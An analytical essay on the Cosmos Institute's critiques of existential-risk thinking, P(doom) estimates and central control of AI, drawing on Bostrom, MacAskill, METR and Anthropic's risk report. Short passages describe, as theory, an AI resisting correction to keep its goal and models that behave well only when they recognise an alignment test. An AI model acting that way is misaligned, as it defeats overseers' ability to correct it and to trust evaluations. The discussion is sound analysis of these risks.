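# The Cosmos Institute's case against existential-risk thinking and central control of AI

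## What the Cosmos Institute objects to in existential-risk thinking

The Cosmos Institute is a nonprofit that funds research, software prototypes and teaching on how people can live well with artificial intelligence. Brendan McCord founded and chairs it. He previously spent 610 days underwater as a submarine officer, built the US Defense Department's first applied AI organization and founded two AI startups that sold for a combined $400 million, according to his biography in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture* (2026). He turned to philosophy around 2021, after the startups sold and his second child was born.

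The institute opened its programmes in September 2024. It funds the Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford, led by the philosopher Philipp Koralus. According to Daily Nous' *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* (2024), philosophers and technologists at the lab try to turn philosophical concepts into open-source software. The institute's fellows receive a pro rata stipend of $75,000 a year for up to a year, according to Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships*. The institute also gives grants of $2,000 to $10,000, and McCord and Green (2025) report in *From Philosophy to Code* that it backed 100 projects in the previous year.

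Much of what Cosmos publishes argues against a view of AI that starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who hold this view worry mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

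McCord set out his objections in *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, an essay on the institute's blog. It dates from around the end of 2023 or the start of 2024. The news aggregator Techmeme listed it on 4 January 2024, and a reader commenting below the essay described an article from May 2023 as being from "earlier this year".

### Three schools and their rival

McCord uses "existential pessimism" as a collective name for three movements, which he calls "three philosophies in a trench coat". The people he describes do not use the term.

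McCord thinks rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism have merged into a single fear that superintelligence will kill us all. Rationalism grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays and Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, among readers who wanted to reason better. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its best-known argument about extinction comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. As *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarizes it, extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent a future that could hold more than 10^23 human lives. Effective altruism, whose most prominent philosopher is William MacAskill, uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good.

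The word "pessimism" fits the rationalists badly. McCord himself describes them as people who hope to overcome suffering and death through technology, and contrasts them with accelerationists, who he says begin from gratitude for what technology has achieved. When McCord announced his programmes on LessWrong, the forum where many rationalists write, a user called RobertM pointed out the inconsistency. Rationalists are pessimistic about AI as it is now being developed, but many are enthusiastic about other technologies.

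McCord also calls existential pessimism the "intellectual incumbent", and his evidence is financial. He counted $883 million in "total economic activity" over ten years, then raised the figure to about $1.5 billion after learning of more gifts. He does not define economic activity, though the correction suggests that donations make up a good part of it. The figure also covers a whole cluster of organizations, so it does not measure spending on AI safety research. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp put the amount that Open Philanthropy, a major funder in this field, had directed to alignment-focused research at $336 million. Either sum is a lot of funding for a young school of thought, but if the pessimists were incumbents, it was in institutes and fellowships. Both sums are small beside the hundreds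 of billions of dollars that companies are investing in computing facilities, according to Clark (2026) in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*.

Accelerationists want AI and technology in general developed as fast as possible. McCord has more in common with them than with the pessimists, since he too thinks that the future is open and that markets draw on knowledge no planner could collect. He disagrees with them about what progress is for. Some "effective accelerationists" see human beings as products of thermodynamics who may have to give way to machines, while others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, see AI as an immensely powerful tool. If AI is a tool, McCord argues, somebody has to decide what it should do, which raises all the moral and political questions that accelerationists dismiss. If it is the next stage of a natural process, then people are passive instruments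 of that process, and it makes little sense to speak of liberating them. He adds that accelerationists have kept Locke and Montesquieu's support for markets but dropped the rights and limited government that both thinkers relied on to guide progress.

Still, McCord's views are sometimes close to those of effective accelerationists. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports their argument that people will learn only by doing, and McCord wants reforms that preserve "our ability to learn as we go". In his LessWrong post he called a pause in AI development both impossible in an open society and unwise. On Joe Lonsdale's podcast, in *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, he later divided the debate into four camps, adding regulators and techno-authoritarians to the doomsayers and accelerationists.

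### Reason as the updating of probabilities

McCord writes that rationalism amounts to a "very myopic notion of rationality", built on Bayesian updating and a value function over outcomes. Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. Suppose a woman gives a hypothesis odds of 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. She multiplies the odds by three to get 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. The value function assigns a number to every possible outcome. To choose an action, she weights each outcome's number by its probability under that action and takes the action with the highest total.

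McCord says that Plato, Aristotle and Kant would have found this picture of reason alien. The complaint points to a real gap, because the procedure doesn't determine which outcomes deserve high numbers, so a person could follow it perfectly in pursuit of something worthless.

In a reply to McCord's essay, RobertM asked him what a less myopic rationality would look like and which failures he had seen. McCord answers neither question in the essay, but he partly answers the first in a 2026 question-and-answer session with readers. Drawing on Koralus, he says that questions direct reasoning, and that minds go wrong by asking shallow questions or closing an inquiry too early, as well as by reaching false conclusions. That standard is usable, but he does not apply it to any particular argument for AI risk, which is what RobertM and a second commenter had asked for.

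The charge that these schools have reduced reason to updating probabilities does not hold for one of the arguments he might have started with, on which much of their worry rests. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. This is a philosophical claim about which kinds of mind are possible, and Bostrom argues for it as a philosopher would, without updating probabilities.

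McCord discusses the thesis but gets it partly wrong. He describes it as the claim that intelligence "has no bearing on morality, control, or alignment". This is close enough on morality, since if Bostrom is right, a brilliant system could care only about making paper clips. It is wrong on control, because Bostrom's paper pairs the thesis with another, instrumental convergence, in which intelligence matters a great deal. Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually achieve more of it by staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged and gathering resources. Capable agents with very different goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, and more capable agents will be better at achieving them. McCord writes that such a machine might seek power "almost for its own sake", but Bostrom argues that it would seek power as a means to its goal, even a dull one.

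Orthogonality alone also doesn't imply disaster, because it leaves open how likely builders are to end up with a bad combination of intelligence and goal.

A reader of Plato might give Bostrom an old reply, that real understanding includes some grasp of the good. McCord comes close to this in 2026, when he defines intelligence as the capacity to learn from reality, inquire into it well and be corrected by it. Bostrom means something narrower, roughly skill at finding means to ends. But it is hard to see how the broader definition would help, because a system that had only the narrower skill, but had a great deal of it, would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent.

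### Morality in a single currency

McCord objects that effective altruism makes unlike goods interchangeable. He thinks a parent's love, a soldier's self-sacrifice and a believer's devotion differ in kind, and that a common unit of welfare, the "util", allows people to trade them as if they were the same. He also believes effective altruists are inconsistent, because they say reason gives no ground for caring more about people who are near, but assume it gives a ground for letting the amount of suffering count for more than the kind.

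A reader replied to him in the comments on the Cosmos blog that more suffering is worse than less, and that anyone who spends limited resources on relieving it is already ranking kinds of suffering, with or without a theory. That seems right. Ignoring distance is also consistent with counting numbers, since both follow from the idea that each person matters. The objection that love and devotion are incommensurable is stronger, and the reader's point about ranking does not answer it.

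McCord's objection does not depend on his politics. Müller and Spielkamp, who favour far more regulation than he does and do not mention Cosmos, complain that moral views that are hard to express as calculations lose out for that reason alone. They hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights.

McCord goes further when he says that effective altruists place arguments about competing ends beyond rational inquiry. RobertM replied that few of them are strict utilitarians and that arguing about ends is the movement's "whole deal". The recent views of MacAskill, whom McCord calls the movement's chief theorist, support RobertM's reply. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argues against aiming at any fixed utopia. He says that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian because nobody yet knows what an ideal future would be, and that locking in today's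 best guess would lock in errors we cannot see. He would rather reach "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something good. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of deliberating and left the results open. He wants power spread widely, partly because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, the research group where he works, opens with the complaint that almost nobody has described a positive future after superintelligence. McCord had made much the same complaint about his two camps two years earlier.

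MacAskill, the movement's leading philosopher, has even been working on a theory in which variety has value of its own. Under this "saturation view", each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value, so the best future contains many kinds of experience rather than endless copies of the single best one. He is trying to build into his theory of value the same concern that McCord's essay raises when it warns against a "dominant monoculture".

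The theory still ranks whole worlds on one scale, however. The summary of the interview lists as its main drawback that extra suffering of a kind that already exists can matter only up to a cap, no matter how many beings suffer. McCord could fairly say that this problem comes from forcing moral life into a formula. The two men also disagree about method. McCord favours gradual, decentralized reform, in which decisions and power over AI are spread among many people and institutions, none of which controls the rest. MacAskill thinks fixing obvious problems one at a time is inadequate, because it could miss a threat on the scale of extinction. Since the interview came more than two years after the essay, it is better evidence about effective altruism now than about whether McCord was being fair when he wrote.

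### What attention to extinction may hide

McCord argues that longtermists focus so much on the extreme case that they overlook the isolation caused by hyper-stimulating entertainment, the spread of propaganda, and the end of white-collar jobs, all of which are already happening. He adds a slower harm, drawn from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy. Tocqueville thought that citizens who stop deferring to an upper class start deferring to impersonal authorities. A personalized AI that gave everybody similar, neutral-sounding answers could become such an authority, and people would lose the ability to form their own judgments without noticing.

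RobertM replied that none of this refutes the case for concern about extinction. He also said, citing only his own experience, that the average longtermist working on AI risk has probably thought about these everyday problems more than 99 per cent of the population. Some later evidence supports him. MacAskill asks in the interview whether AI will foster trust or dependence, and worries that a few people inside AI companies are setting the character of systems that advise millions. When McCord was asked in 2026 who was working on tools for better human reasoning, he named Forethought and the Future of Life Foundation alongside projects Cosmos had funded.

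But MacAskill also calls the character of AI systems the most underrated way to bring about a good future, and says he has spent years insisting that there is more to get right than alignment. His need to keep repeating this suggests that many in the community weren't listening. McCord's charge about where the community's attention went looks partly right to observers and insiders alike, but it gives no reason to think extinction unlikely.

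Müller and Spielkamp make a version of the objection that should trouble longtermists more, because it starts from their own priorities. They argue that human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to coordinate and so cannot deal with an existential threat. Even someone who cared only about survival would therefore have reason to care about ordinary harms. Müller and Spielkamp concede that showing how far longtermists neglect such chains would take empirical research.

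### Where the camps overlap

In the essay, McCord sympathizes with the concern about catastrophe and encourages constructive work on "species-level catastrophes". He declines to make it his focus, in part because he doubts that human reason can foresee or wholly shape the long-term effects of technology. RobertM thought this argument was too broad, because McCord evidently expects his own path to have better consequences than the alternatives and so must think some reasoning about the future is worth doing.

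By 2026 he was more specific. When a reader asked whether superintelligence would be safe and aligned, he said he did not take that for granted. He would trust very capable systems only as far as they remain "corrigible, contestable", and embedded in institutions that preserve human judgment, with people able to question, revise and refuse their guidance. He still worries most that a capable system will erode people's capacity for inquiry and self-government even if it works as intended.

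In AI safety research, a "corrigible" system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. If instrumental convergence is right, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, since changing its goal would stop it from pursuing the old one. McCord makes corrigibility a condition without saying how anyone would meet it, so on this point he depends on the success of the safety researchers he criticizes.

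Some people concerned with AI safety already work with McCord. Tianyi Alex Qiu, a current Cosmos fellow, used to work on safety and alignment at the AI company Anthropic. McCord's original essay names Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, as a founding fellow of the institute, and Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture* (2026) announced him as both. The lecture's advertised subject was how to live a self-directed life as AI becomes part of it, which is also McCord's subject. When Clark spoke at Oxford on 20 May, he also told the audience that there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills every person on the planet. He said that slowing development "elegantly" would likely be a good thing if it were possible, but that he did not see it happening without global coordination.

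## Whether a probability of extinction can guide decisions

People who share Clark's worry often express it as P(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as a joke among rationalists in the late 2000s and spread after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI in 2023. Harry Law attacks P(doom) in *Not Even Wrong*, a February 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute. The title is the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's insult for a theory too far from any evidence to be proved false. Law thinks AI risk deserves attention, but that nobody should use P(doom) to guide spending or legislation.

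### Law's case against the number

Law begins with how widely estimates of the chance of doom vary. Yudkowsky puts it at 95 per cent or more, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, and Andreessen at zero. (Zero is odd even by Bayesian standards, since no evidence could raise it.) Law says we would begin to doubt cardiologists who looked at the same scans and put one patient's risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1 to 99 per cent.

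If a forecaster has given hundreds of events a 17 per cent chance, and about 17 per cent of them have happened, her next 17 per cent forecast deserves some trust. But she built that record on events such as elections and ceasefires, which resolve soon and resemble earlier ones, so it gives no evidence of how well she would forecast extinction.

Extinction also lacks a reference class, the set of similar events from which one can take a ratio. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six, and others could check his figure against the records. Law, using an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek, says that treating probability as a degree of confidence doesn't remove the need for a reference class, because anyone who puts a probability on a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. Extinction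 through AI could be a case of new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or a change in the nature of intelligence. Each description leads to a different probability, and there is no principled way to choose between them.

The last premise comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where people understand a situation too poorly to calculate them. Bayesians reply that a person can always state a degree of belief. In response, Law agrees but says the result only looks like a risk estimate, because no outcome can show it to be wrong. Someone who gives extinction a 30 per cent chance has allowed for both extinction and survival. Law concludes that nobody should multiply such a number by the value of humanity's future and use the product to set budgets.

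### What surveyed researchers answered

Law also cites a mean of about 14 per cent among AI researchers. The figure most likely comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The mean is a poor guide to the typical answer because a minority of very high answers raises it. The survey used four versions of the question. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, the median answer was 5 per cent on three versions and 10 per cent on the other. Still, depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance.

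That survey is now three years old. A newer one, from February 2026, covers 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, many of them leaders in AI safety. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and their mean was 34 per cent. People who think the risk is high are more likely to go to such a summit, so these figures can't show that researchers in general have grown more worried.

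Some of the spread in estimates that troubles Law arises because people are answering different questions. Some count only the death of every human, while others include a permanent loss of control, and their time frames vary from the next ten years to the whole century. Some people give a low number because they expect everyone to see the danger and slow down, so their estimates are not an argument against slowing down.

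### Predicting something that has never happened

A missing reference class doesn't rule out a probability. If astronomers on a planet that no asteroid had ever struck saw one approaching, they could work out the chance of an impact from its orbit, and the damage from its mass and speed. Hájek's argument doesn't help Law much here either, because it applies to every one-off event. Law is happy for a good forecaster to put the chance of a ceasefire at 17 per cent, but that forecaster could get different numbers by classing the ceasefire by region or by the length of the war.

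But Law makes a better argument almost in passing. Astronomers agree on the mechanics behind their predictions. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had models that predicted deaths from hospital admissions, and they could check those predictions against the deaths that followed. AI researchers have no agreed theory for predicting, from a model's behaviour in the laboratory, what a far more capable successor would do to humanity.

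A Bayesian has a problem when rival theories predict the same evidence. Suppose one theory holds that AI systems will obey people until they are strong enough to win a fight, and another holds that they will always obey. Both predict obedience today, so observing it, however often, doesn't change the odds between them. Rival camps could make progress by finding a test for which their theories predict different results, and agreeing beforehand whether each result should raise or lower their estimates. Until they do, much of the difference between a 5 percent and a 50 percent estimate of extinction risk will come from what people believed at the outset.

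A probability of doom by a given date is still meaningful, because events can count for or against it. Suppose a pessimist puts doom by 2100 at 95 per cent and an optimist puts it at 5 per cent. If humanity is doing well in 2100, the optimist will have given that outcome nineteen times the probability that the pessimist did, which would count heavily against the pessimist's estimate. But that evidence would come too late to guide decisions, and if the pessimist is right, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates.

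Law also says that Bayesian probability requires precise credences. Many Bayesians do require them, but others allow a person to hold a range, say 1 to 20 per cent, when her evidence doesn't justify anything narrower. A range seems a more honest way to report what people know about AI, though whether it is useful depends on the decision.

### How much precision a decision needs

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance, *p*, of losing 1,000 units. The measure reduces the expected loss by ½ × *p* × 1,000, or 500*p*. It is worth taking if 500*p* is greater than 1, which means *p* is above 0.2 per cent. If it cost 100 units, it would be worth taking only if *p* were above 20 per cent.

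| Chance of the loss | Expected loss averted | Worth 1 unit? | Worth 100 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | No | No |
| 1% | 5 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 25 | Yes | No |
| 25% | 125 | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 475 | Yes | Yes |

People who put the probability of extinction at 1 per cent and at 95 per cent should both buy the cheap version, as should someone whose estimate ranges from 1 to 20 per cent. At a price of 100 units, the median summit attendee, at 25 per cent, should still buy, but the median researcher of 2023, at 5 per cent, should not.

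The researchers whom Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed fit this pattern fairly well. They broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, which requires little sacrifice. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and slowing down could require a very large sacrifice.

Liron Shapira, who asks the guests on his show *Doom Debates* for their P(doom), defends the question on similar grounds, though he was answering another critic of the term, not Law. He grants that arguing over 30 or 70 per cent would waste time if nearly everyone's answer lay between 10 and 90, but more than a third of his guests don't accept a figure in that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put the chance above 90 per cent and Ball put it below 0.1 per cent. Shapira thinks those two answers explain most of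 their disagreement about policy. He considers the number worth knowing, even though it carries only about one bit of information.

Anyone who declines to give a number still has to make the decision. A government that accepts the other figures in the example but refuses the 1-unit measure is acting as if the chance were below 0.2 per cent. Law's doubts apply to that figure as much as to 15 per cent.

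Law replies that institutions routinely act under real uncertainty. Governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability for the next one. He would have them fund a mix of approaches, start with the cheapest reversible measures, and require visible milestones before committing more. This is good advice, and it favours measures like the 1-unit one. But somebody still has to decide how much of the budget AI should get and how much observed harm is too much, and it is hard to see how they could do so without a rough idea of how likely the worst outcome is. Small reversible steps also work best against harms that build up slowly, and a mistake that led to extinction might leave no chance to correct it.

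The weakest part of the worked example is its assumption that the cheap measure would halve the risk. Nobody has a track record of estimating that figure either. If the measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth taking only if the probability of disaster were above 10 per cent, and people who put that probability at 1 per cent and at 95 per cent would no longer agree on it. The calculation also depends on the difference between the chance of disaster with the measure and the chance without it, and a single P(doom) doesn't separate the two. Law is therefore right that P(doom) is a bad tool, though he gives a different reason.

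### When the loss has no limit

For the 1-unit measure that halves the risk, the threshold is 2 divided by the size of the loss. If the loss is a million units, the measure is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 0.0002 per cent. If each of the longtermist's 10^23 future lives counts as a unit, the threshold is effectively zero. Almost any precaution then looks worth taking, and so does its opposite if someone can tell a story in which the opposite saves us.

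This problem is called Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but promises an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. However little you believe him, he can raise the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, two of the people most worried about AI, did much to make the problem known, and Law acknowledges that rationalists recognize it.

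Most prominent advocates of AI safety don't rely on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain, and even the median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is far higher than the chance that the mugger in Pascal's mugging will keep his promise. Refusing to board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing isn't a philosophical confusion. Some longtermist arguments do rely on the size of the future to make up for a small probability, and those are open to the Pascal's mugging objection.

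The defence has a drawback, though. An advocate who says the risk is high has to show that it is, and she lacks the theory to do so. She has a stronger case if she counts only the people now alive, which limits the loss, and argues for measures whose downsides are small enough that a 1 per cent chance of extinction would justify them. That argument would not support a long halt to AI development unless she also showed that halting would do little harm.

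### Evidence about particular models

Law wants falsifiable claims instead of P(doom). Researchers can predict that a particular training method will produce deceptive behaviour, or that models above some level of capability will resist correction, and then test the prediction. He says safety researchers already do this in their daily work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a recent attempt to judge catastrophic risk in this way. It covers the models the company had by July 2026 and breaks the danger into separate claims, for example that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports these claims with its experience of earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)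 notes.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on their view that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

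Much of this fits Law's alternative. The claims concern particular models, and a good enough test could refute some of them. METR's main reason for reassurance will also weaken predictably as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Law recommends such thresholds, but the dispute over whether the models had crossed this one suggests that thresholds alone won't settle matters.

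The step that Law distrusts remains, because "low" and "very unlikely" are probabilities expressed in words, and they concern a catastrophe that has never happened. Leaving out the percentage makes them harder to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains, much as Law does, that AI companies' claims about risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, wants binding standards across the industry to keep people from losing control of AI. She proposes that companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can form their own views.

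Cotra also points to a problem that Law does not address. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on such tests. Anthropic lists a related worry among the limitations of its own report, which is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Law's alternative depends on experiments that can prove a researcher wrong, and a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass them all.

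## Whether AI should be controlled from the centre

Even if tests cannot settle how dangerous a model is, somebody has to decide who may build and use it. Many people who fear a catastrophe would give that decision to governments or an international body. Writers for Cosmos would rather no single authority made it.

Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* distinguishes two Greek words for order. *Taxis* is order that somebody designs and imposes, while *cosmos*, the word in the institute's name, is order that grows out of many people's separate choices, as a language or a market does. The essay favours *cosmos* partly because when many groups try different things, people can copy what works and abandon what doesn't. It argues that a central project runs fewer experiments, that its leaders can select only for what they are able to notice, and that its failures are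 total.

McCord made the political case in *AI: Standing at the Crossroads* (2025), a paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship. He wrote that existential pessimists support measures ranging from pauses in development to bombing data centres, and above all want centralized, transnational governance. He also cited a warning from Clark, who is himself worried about AI, that the most committed safety advocates may drift towards authoritarian measures.

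McCord is almost as critical of regulation on a smaller scale. Answering readers' questions in 2026, he called the European Union's AI Act a "compliance moat" that only the largest companies can afford to cross, and said it did essentially nothing about the risks it addressed. He gave no evidence for either claim. The first is plausible, since a $1 million legal bill would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but a tiny share of a large AI developer's. However, the Act, as adopted in 2024, places its extra duties about severe, large-scale risks only on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. By default, these are models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, which few small companies can afford.

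He also opposes a single global regime for AI. He thinks closed, centralized systems such as China's are brittle, but he calls this view "a bet, not a proof" and says he would take seriously any evidence that decentralization did worse in a field he cares about.

### Why a planner would lack the knowledge

Alex Chalmers supplies much of the theory behind that bet in *AI won't fix central planning*, a March 2026 essay for Cosmos. In the 1960s the economist Oskar Lange described the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and thought a computer could solve the market's equations in under a second. Chalmers thinks Lange misunderstood what markets do, and that people who expect superintelligence to make central planning work repeat his mistake.

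He begins with Friedrich Hayek's distinction between two kinds of knowledge. One person or system can hold general rules, such as the laws of chemistry, and language models arguably do this very well. Knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among many people, such as the farmer who knows which corner of a field drains badly. Some of this knowledge is tacit, so people can use it but can't put it into words. A bank manager who meets a borrower may sense that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time, without being able to list those cues.

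Chalmers argues that a planner couldn't replace people's judgment by having a model learn the same cues from video, because choosing what to record already takes that judgment. He adds that even a complete record would leave out alertness, which means noticing what you can do with the facts you have. He borrows an example from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother pays a salesman $5 for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a plastic container. She had both in her kitchen and could have made the toy for less than a dollar, but it hadn't occurred to her to put them together.

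Finally, some knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. No planner could have collected that preference beforehand, because the product helped create it. Gambles like this one produce prices, which other people can respond to without knowing the reasons behind them.

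This argument is least secure where it depends on what AI can't yet do. Chalmers concedes that driving once looked like tacit knowledge too. When he wrote that AI falters at complicated social reasoning, a reader on the Cosmos blog replied that predictions of this form "have not had a great decade". The Walkman example applies even to a superintelligence, which would still have to release the product to find out whether people wanted it, unless it could predict their future wants better than they can.

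The same reader agreed that AI won't produce a fully planned economy, but pointed out that society could still become far more centralized than it is. Cells in a human body do most of their work locally, as ants in a colony do, yet information flows through the body in a far more centralized way than through a colony. An argument against total planning doesn't refute the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, whom Chalmers criticizes. They argue that AI could erode the traditional advantages of decentralization by turning tacit knowledge into data.

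Hayek's argument does not count against every central rule. A government needs to know far less to ban the sale of smallpox samples than to decide how much bread each town gets. Cosmos's essay on decentralization praises general, abstract rules of property, contract and tort as the framework within which order can grow. Rules for AI safety fall somewhere between these two cases, because officials would have to know which abilities are dangerous and how to detect them. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against detailed instructions for building and using AI than against a ban on a few dangerous acts.

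### Bargaining between personal agents

Opponents of central control need another way to deal with the harm people's choices do to others. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes one in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which Cosmos published in September 2025. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that left both better off. In practice it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments issue blunt rules. Krier thinks personal AI agents, each acting on one person's wishes, could make such deals for pennies.

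In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent pays residents to use their street. Suppose three households would accept the fumes for $2, $3 and $4, and the short cut saves the driver $11. The harm totals $9, so a total payment of $10 leaves both the driver and the street better off. If the short cut saved only $5, the driver would go round rather than pay $9. A ban on trucks would lose the $2 net gain from the $11 short cut. With neither a ban nor bargaining, the driver would take even the $5 short cut, which does $4 more harm than it saves.

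Who holds the right at the start affects who pays. If trucks may use any street, the residents have to pay the driver at least $5 to give up a short cut worth $5. The truck still goes round, but now at the residents' expense. Krier admits that the outcome can change as well, because a poor farmer who needs cash may accept a low price from a factory for the right to pollute. He calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice and would leave changes to it to democratic politics.

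The bargain can also easily fail. If every household can refuse, each has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and if all three ask for $4, the total of $12 prevents a deal worth making. Krier proposes a club in which residents privately state the least they would accept and all receive the same price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But if all three must agree, that price has to satisfy the household that needs $4, so the total is still $12 and the deal fails again. Paying each household its own stated minimum could reduce the total to $9, but households would then have a reason to overstate their minimums.

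Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, and make anyone who vetoes a project compensate everyone who loses out as a result. These measures would discourage holdouts. But he stresses that the institutions can be voluntary, and people who profit from holding out are unlikely to join one that taxes them for it.

Three or more parties may never reach a stable agreement, even when transaction costs are low. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes this problem as a direct challenge to broad readings of Coase. Suppose any two of three firms can share $12 by shutting out the third. Two agree on $6 each, the excluded firm offers one of them $7, and the firm now left out makes a better offer. Agents that bargain in milliseconds would only repeat this cycle faster. Coase knew of such examples and said they had not changed his views.

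Another reader worried that people with more powerful agents, most likely the rich, would outwit everyone else. Krier suggests public vouchers for basic agents, which would give everyone an agent, though some people would still have better ones.

Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial announced for June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in California. Each visitor who stayed more than a day would get an agent that could propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. This is an easy test of bargaining, since the visitors chose to come and have little to gain by holding out over dinner plans.

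Krier himself says bargaining can't deal with catastrophe. Someone who intends to release a pathogen won't negotiate, and no price can cover a threat to civilization. He leaves such dangers to the state, which must set absolute limits on what agents may do. Accidents raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20 million.

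### When one mistake is enough

Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the passage, in which governments might try to ban nuclear physics research or eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electricity. Most people are decent, but that wouldn't help much, because a few who weren't could destroy a great many cities.

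Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things that almost everyone condemns, and global governance is weak. His threshold for devastation is lower than extinction. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* reports that the death of 15 per cent of the world's people would count, as would a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

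If AI is such a technology, Cosmos's argument about mistakes favours central control instead. Suppose each organization that can build some dangerous system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that at least one of *n* independent organizations does so is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10 per cent a year for ten organizations and 63 per cent for a hundred. More experiments help when people can learn from the failures and carry on, but each one adds to the danger if a single failure would ruin everyone. A central authority with a 3 per cent chance of causing such a disaster each year would still be safer than the ten organizations together.

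This calculation leaves out any danger from the authority itself. It also assumes that nine careful organizations could do nothing to protect the world from the tenth.

McCord's original essay overstates Bostrom's position when it says he recommends a world sovereign. Bostrom claims only that if the world is vulnerable in this way, stabilizing it would take much greater powers of policing and global governance. Countries might acquire enough of those powers through treaties and inspections, without a single ruler. Still, McCord has reason to be alarmed. Bostrom describes a possible "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag that sends out video and sound. Software checks the feed, and officers check it too when something looks suspicious.

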